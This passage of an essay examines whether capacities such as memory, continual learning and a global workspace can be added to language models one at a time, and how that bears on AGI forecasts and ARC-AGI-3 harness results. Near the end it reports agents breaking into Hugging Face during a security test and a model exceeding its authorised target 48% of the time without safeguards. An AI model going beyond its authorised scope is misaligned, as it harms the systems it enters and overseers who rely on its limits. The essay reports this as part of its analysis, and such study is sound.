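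Every model in every language scored less than half as well on questions that required changing viewpoint as on basic facts, except for one very small model that scored poorly even on the basic facts. When told to answer directly in English, Qwen3.5-Flash scored 98.4 out of 100 for recording what was in or on what, but got none of the rotation questions right.

People did even worse, scoring zero on viewpoint in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues tested at least three native speakers of each language and didn't let them take notes. The researchers infer that text overloads people's verbal working memory, and that the same limit may explain the models' failures. But they counted skipped questions as wrong, and when everyone scores zero, agreement between languages is little evidence about the cause.

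Pan and colleagues have proposed a better test, and predict that notes will raise the overall viewpoint score from about 14% to between 35 and 50%, while scores on simpler questions stay almost the same. If they are right, the models are limited more by having nowhere to store a layout than by a lack of spatial knowledge. The study also left out models that produce long chains of reasoning by default, so it probably understates what the best current systems can do with text.

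### When one capacity changes all the others

Fodor distinguished vertical faculties, which each deal with one subject, such as music or arithmetic, from horizontal faculties, such as memory, attention or judgement, which serve every subject. He credited the idea of vertical faculties to Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology. Gall was wrong that bumps on the skull reveal a person's faculties, but he also thought that there was no general memory and that each faculty had its own.

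If Gall had been right, developers could give an AI system a memory for rooms without affecting anything else. Continual learning, the ability to retain what a system learns in use, looks more like a horizontal faculty, one that serves many kinds of thought. If the friend mentioned that she had sold the sofa and bought a piano, a system that learned continually would model her room differently the next time she called. It would also stop suggesting cushions, and might take the piano into account when she asked about noise and neighbours.

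A developer can supply some of this with separate software that saves notes and searches them later. This does not change the language model's weights, and anyone can read or delete the notes. But the notes contain only what the system recorded, and some skills are hard to write down. People who move a lot of furniture get better at judging whether a piano will fit through a door, but they could not put most of what they have learned into words.

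To retain skills of this kind, a system probably has to change its weights as it works, which risks disturbing other abilities that use the same weights. If a scene builder exchanges activations with the language model, every change to the model may also weaken the connection between them. Earlier safety and accuracy tests may no longer describe the system that people are using. Continual learning by keeping notes is fairly easy to separate from the rest of a system, but continual learning by changing the main weights may be the least separable capacity anyone has proposed to add. Storing the new learning in an adapter would be a compromise between the two.

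Memory, reasoning and autonomy can also strengthen each other. Suppose a system needs 20 minutes to work out how to get a piano into a certain kind of flat, but one minute to apply a method it remembers. Ten such flats take 200 minutes without memory and 29 minutes with it (20 + 9 × 1). Memory alone would not have helped, because the system needed reasoning to find a method worth remembering. A system with enough autonomy to set its own intermediate goals could also decide which methods to practise.

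Capacities that are more useful together may still be separable, just as a pen is more useful with paper even though different factories make them. People who expect rapid progress can cite the same observation, since each added capacity would make the earlier ones more valuable.

The effect of adding a capacity late depends on whether capacities help each other in use or while they develop. If they help each other in use, the last one added may bring the largest gain, because the capacities it helps are already there. If van der Maas's theory about how abilities grow together also applies to AI, a capacity added late has missed most of the help it could have received, and the others have developed without it. Reasoning and memory plainly help each other in use, but nobody knows how much a language model loses by learning to reason long before it learns to remember.

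### What a model could learn in principle

A language model that can write out its reasoning can use its own text as working memory. If it has enough room to write and applies the right rule at each step, it can carry out any procedure that a computer can. It could work out the view from the sofa by writing down coordinates and doing the arithmetic. So in principle it can manage any mode of thought, and anyone who says a language model can't do something must mean that training won't teach it to.

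In 1983, Fodor responded to psychologists who hoped to build every mental process out of simple elements. He agreed that one could make a visual scene recogniser out of such elements, because a scene recogniser is a kind of computer. But he argued that it doesn't follow that a system could construct one from the information its experience provides. So even if a network can implement a process, training may not produce it.

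Pan and colleagues' results show, on a small scale, that a model with room to write out coordinates may not make good use of it. When they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step in English, its score on viewpoint questions rose from 10.2% to 42.7%. The same kind of instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 15.6 points.

Optimists about training can point to evolution, which had no plan and still produced every part of human thought. Larger networks and more training might produce parts that smaller networks showed no sign of. Reinforcement learning might even teach models to experiment with ways of training themselves, which could be much faster than evolution. But training improves a network in small steps, and each step has to help. A new process that is useful only once many of its parts are in place may therefore never develop, however many layers the developer adds.

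This dispute is mostly about what is hard to build. If general training produces the missing processes, they will be changes to one network, and nobody will have added them separately. If it doesn't, developers will have more reason to build components. Someone can therefore be very optimistic about AI and still think that adding modes of thought one at a time is the wrong approach.

### A shared workspace

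Capacities that developers can build separately still have to work together. If each of ten components exchanges information directly with every other, developers must build 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 connections, and an eleventh component needs ten more. If all the components read from and write to one shared space instead, the first ten need ten connections and the eleventh needs one more.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, proposes that the mind has something like this. Many specialised processes run at once, mostly outside awareness. They compete for space in a small workspace, whose contents are available to all of them. Baars and Murray Shanahan later suggested this as an answer to the frame problem. No central process has to search everything a person knows, because each specialised process can check whether the current contents are relevant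 to it. When the friend mentions breakfast, for example, a process that handles information about the sun can respond.

A workspace would also suit developers who want to replace parts, because its components share only their results. Carruthers argued that if one system had access to the inner workings of another, nobody could alter the second without altering the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this argument, since a monitor might work in the same way whatever it monitors. Even if the argument fails, a common format for results would make replacement easier.

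Language models may have developed a workspace without anyone designing one. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in Anthropic's Claude with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens estimates how, on average across many contexts, a model's internal activations affect what it later writes. If an activation tends to make the word "window" more likely later, the model is in a sense ready to say "window", even if it never does.

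The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), Deric Bownds describes it as a privileged set that the model can report, reason with deliberately and use flexibly, while most of the model's processing stays automatic and inaccessible. He adds that the J-space has all five properties the researchers tested for.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They place the J-space in a band of the network's intermediate layers. Their commentary is not fully independent, because Anthropic invited it and the report was changing during their discussions with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. The term "workspace" in this sense describes how information moves, so a system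 could have one without being conscious.

The finding is encouraging for attempts to add new capacities, because the model may already solve part of the integration problem. But the processes that share the J-space learned to use it while training together in one network. A scene builder added from outside would have to learn the same format, much as a vision encoder has to learn to produce numbers that a language model can use.

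The lens also detects what a model is ready to put into words, so it is better suited to finding an answer such as "on the right" than a whole layout, which may consist of hundreds of positions that nobody would say aloud. A developer could test this by attaching a scene builder to a model and looking for the builder's results in the J-space. If only the final answer appeared there, the rest of the system could report which side the window is on, but it would have to query the scene builder again to find out whether the piano blocks the light.

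## What separability implies for near-term forecasts

Even if developers become able to add a scene builder, a memory and a planner to a language model one at a time, human-level AI could still be a long way off. Separability affects how developers can divide the work. To forecast when they will finish, we also need some idea of how long each part will take and whether the list of parts is complete.

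### Similar lists, different dates

In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that it would take about a decade to build an agent that a company could use like an employee or an intern. When Patel asked why not one year or fifty, Karpathy said he was drawing on about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out. The problems felt solvable but hard to him, and a decade seemed about right on average. His list of missing brain parts is also compatible with other estimates. According to Fortune (2025), he added after the interview that ten years ought to count as "very bullish", although it was far longer than many public predictions.

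In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported. That October he wrote in a post, described in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, that a few professionals can now get years of expert work done in weeks. The post is about how differently people experience AI and doesn't give a new date to replace his forecast of a decade.

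Hassabis, who helped develop the scene construction theory, now runs Google DeepMind. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, interviewed him at Davos in January. Hassabis thought AGI would probably need "one or two more big breakthroughs", along the lines of continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Karpathy had also named continual learning as a gap, but Hassabis gave shorter forecasts and shortened them further during 2026:

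| When | Where | Forecast for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Davos | in 5 to 10 years (2031 to 2036) |
| February | New Delhi | in 5 to 8 years (2031 to 2034) |
| About the end of May | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year |
| October | *WSJ Magazine* | in 2 to 3 years (2028 or 2029) |

*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Hassabis's forecasts from Davos and Stanford. His New Delhi forecast comes from *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (Observer, 2026), and his latest from *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Outlets disagree about how his estimate changed in between. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that one magazine gave his previous estimate as three to five years.

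Hassabis's list of missing abilities changed much less than his dates. In April he was still naming continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his dates may not be pure forecasts. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he said on the 20VC podcast that DeepMind was still on track with co-founder Shane Legg's 2010 prediction that AGI would take 20 years. That prediction was made before today's language models existed, so it could not have been based on what they lack.

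Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, disagrees with both men about which kind of system developers should add parts to. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports a talk in Paris on 16 September in which he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He prefers a design called JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), which builds an internal representation of its environment. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he left Meta to build such world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

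LeCun can agree that world modelling is missing and still deny that anyone can usefully add it to a language model. Hassabis told Kantrowitz he was sure large pre-trained models would be a key component of AGI. For him, the open question is whether they will be the only component.

### Four capacities with a 70% chance each

On the podcast, Hassabis said that AGI still required continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. To see which assumptions matter, suppose each has a 70% chance of arriving within three years, a figure invented for illustration.

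| Assumption | Calculation | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs all four, and they are independent | 0.7⁴ | 24% |
| AGI needs all four, and they stand or fall together | 0.7 | 70% |
| Any three are enough, and they are independent | 0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 | 65% |
| AGI needs all four, plus six working connections between pairs, at 95% each | 0.7⁴ × 0.95⁶ | 18% |

Some people who expect rapid progress think the capacities will arrive more or less together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) spoke in November with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, so that limitations such as the large amount of data AI systems need will "melt away" fairly quickly.

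On this view, the four capacities have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance of automated research within the three years, and each capacity has a 95% chance of arriving if that happens and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Each capacity still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of getting all four is now 0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.45⁴, or about 43%.

Erdil doubts that the common cause will be so powerful. He sees only a 10 to 20% chance that, over the next three years, AI systems will keep accelerating AI research, with a fixed supply of computing power, until they produce about ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo could agree about which capacities are missing and still disagree by more than a decade about the date.

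Hassabis's estimate of "one or two" breakthroughs also makes the calculation more favourable. If AGI needed two independent breakthroughs, each with a 70% chance, the chance of both would be 49%. If it needed only one, the chance would be 70%. But one or two breakthroughs would have to achieve a great deal, because Hassabis told Kantrowitz in the same interview that AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso. He also wanted it to have physical intelligence, and thought robotics was still far from that.

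The assumption that any three capacities are enough fits a lower standard for AGI, such as an AI that can do most office jobs. A system that can't learn continually might do those jobs with good notes, and Kelly thought that many jobs don't need all three of his modes. So two people can agree on which capacities are missing but predict different dates for AGI because they define it differently.

Karpathy's experience with early agents, which learned little without pre-training, is closer to the case in which the connections matter. A 95% chance for each connection may also be too generous, since GPT-5.2 gained little from a working rotation program. At 80% per connection, the total chance would be 6%. A shared workspace would reduce the connections from six to four, and at 95% each, the total would be about 20%.

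LeCun's objection would apply to every row of the table. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that language models are the right foundation can't give this route to AGI more than a 10% chance, however confident they are about the four additions.

The result also depends on how finely a forecaster divides the list. If she splits memory into storing and retrieving and gives each a 70% chance, the first row falls from 24% to 17%, though nothing about AI has changed. To be consistent, she should give each half about 84%. Without this adjustment, a long list such as Kelly's table of 49 elements can make AGI look hopeless. But if researchers discover a fifth capacity that AGI needs, also at 70%, the fall to 17% is correct.

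### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. People can solve all the games, but the best AI score at release was about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

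The two set-ups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue with what it has learned.

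| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) helps explain the difference. OpenAI had studied how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played under the official harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol then had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

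This is good evidence that developers can greatly improve a system without changing the model's weights, but weaker evidence that they can add a capacity the model lacks. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the adapter gave Astra conditions it had been trained to use. A scene builder from another developer would be less familiar. The adapter didn't give Astra continual learning either, because it preserved information within a conversation and left the weights unchanged.

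ARC Prize's scores don't show how much each of the adapter's features contributed. With the reasoning setting at "none", there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score rose by more than 60 points. A fuller record of the game may have caused much of that increase.

Astra had also improved on its predecessor under the Standard harness, where Sol had scored only 7.8%. It may have managed this by taking notes on objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. One note listed the turn, the player's coordinates and the direction the player was facing (west). From notes like this, a system can calculate what is on the player's right without a picture, much as the listener can use a few facts about the friend's living room.

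In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat, moving patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. Astra built these components as it needed them, which is more encouraging for short forecasts than the 99.9% score because nobody had to list the missing parts in advance. However, a game shows the player the result of every move, while a program that models the friend's living room can't be corrected this way unless someone asks her.

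Some people will not count help from outside the model towards AGI. In the Davos interview, which CMSWire reprinted, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether a model with a lot of hard-coded material could ever be AGI. Hassabis said no, then added that it depended on what "a lot" meant.

### How people misread progress

A higher benchmark score doesn't always mean that a model has gained the capacity people associate with the benchmark. In September 2026, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this comparison, and criticises OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on the higher score. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement, but the improvement is at learning small games with fixed rules. ARC Prize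 cautions that such games lack the complexity of the real world.

Results on other tests from the same period were more mixed. On TuringSpace, Astra solved only about half of the puzzles that unfold over time. It scored the same as its predecessor on the general index then in use at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and did worse than its predecessor on reasoning over long contexts.

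People can also mistake a failure that persists through several generations of models for a permanent limit. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it expected AI to keep using actions less efficiently than people. Even an AI that solved a game might need to explore far more than a person. By September, with the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that its expectation was wrong for frontier models.

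Karpathy had a similar experience with coding agents, although he never called their problems permanent. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in October 2025 he said agents in general "just don't work" and that autocomplete suited him best for programming. In November he was still writing about 80% of his code by hand, but in December agents were writing about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. The agents still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. The change between November and December shows that he had underestimated how soon agents would be useful for his own work, but it doesn't refute his estimate of a decade, because programming is only part of what an employee does.

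An incomplete list of missing capacities is hard to recognise. In about 2013, when neural networks had become good at recognising images, many researchers turned to agents that used reinforcement learning to play Atari games. Karpathy told Patel that this was a misstep, and that OpenAI made it too in its early years. The researchers knew that agents needed to perceive, act and earn rewards, but they were held back by the lack of the rich representations that later came from pre-training on text.

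A more recent example is staying within the limits users set. *A Definition of AGI*, from 2025, lists ten cognitive abilities, none of which covers this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, according to OpenAI's announcement of Astra. Few employers would leave an agent to work alone without this restraint, so it matters to Karpathy's forecast even if it isn't a cognitive ability and doesn't belong in a definition of AGI.

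### Observations that would favour each side

The case that AI systems can gain capacities separately would become much stronger if developers added one to a finished model without harming its other abilities, then got the same addition to work in another company's model with little further training. Harnesses may provide an early test. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If independent testers found similar gains with several models on games the harness's designers had never seen, that would be good evidence that the help is portable. If each model needed its own harness, or the gains disappeared on unfamiliar games, that would count against portability.

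If Kokotajlo is right, apparently unrelated weaknesses will shrink together as AI systems take over more of the research. His view would look much less likely if AI systems did most of the work at a leading company for a year and progress hardly accelerated. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true and superintelligence doesn't arrive, that will favour his view over Kokotajlo's, though most other people would still consider the year's progress impressive.

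Attempts to give agents whole jobs would provide the most useful evidence about Karpathy's estimate of a decade. That estimate will look reasonable or even optimistic if companies keep finding new gaps in what agents can do each time developers close the old ones, but too long if agents can soon spend months in a job, learn from their mistakes and need little supervision.

LeCun's view would gain support if systems like JEPA learned physical tasks from much less experience than language models need, while language models stopped improving on such tasks despite more training and better tools. Success by robots built around language models would count against his view. Astra's symbolic models of games are some evidence against a strong version of it, though he could reply that a game with fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen.

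Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test doesn't require a list of capacities. Success would be strong evidence of scientific creativity, although it wouldn't show whether the system had gained that creativity separately from its other abilities. Failure would be harder to interpret, because most of the text that developers now use was written after 1911, and the system might fail because it had too little to learn from.
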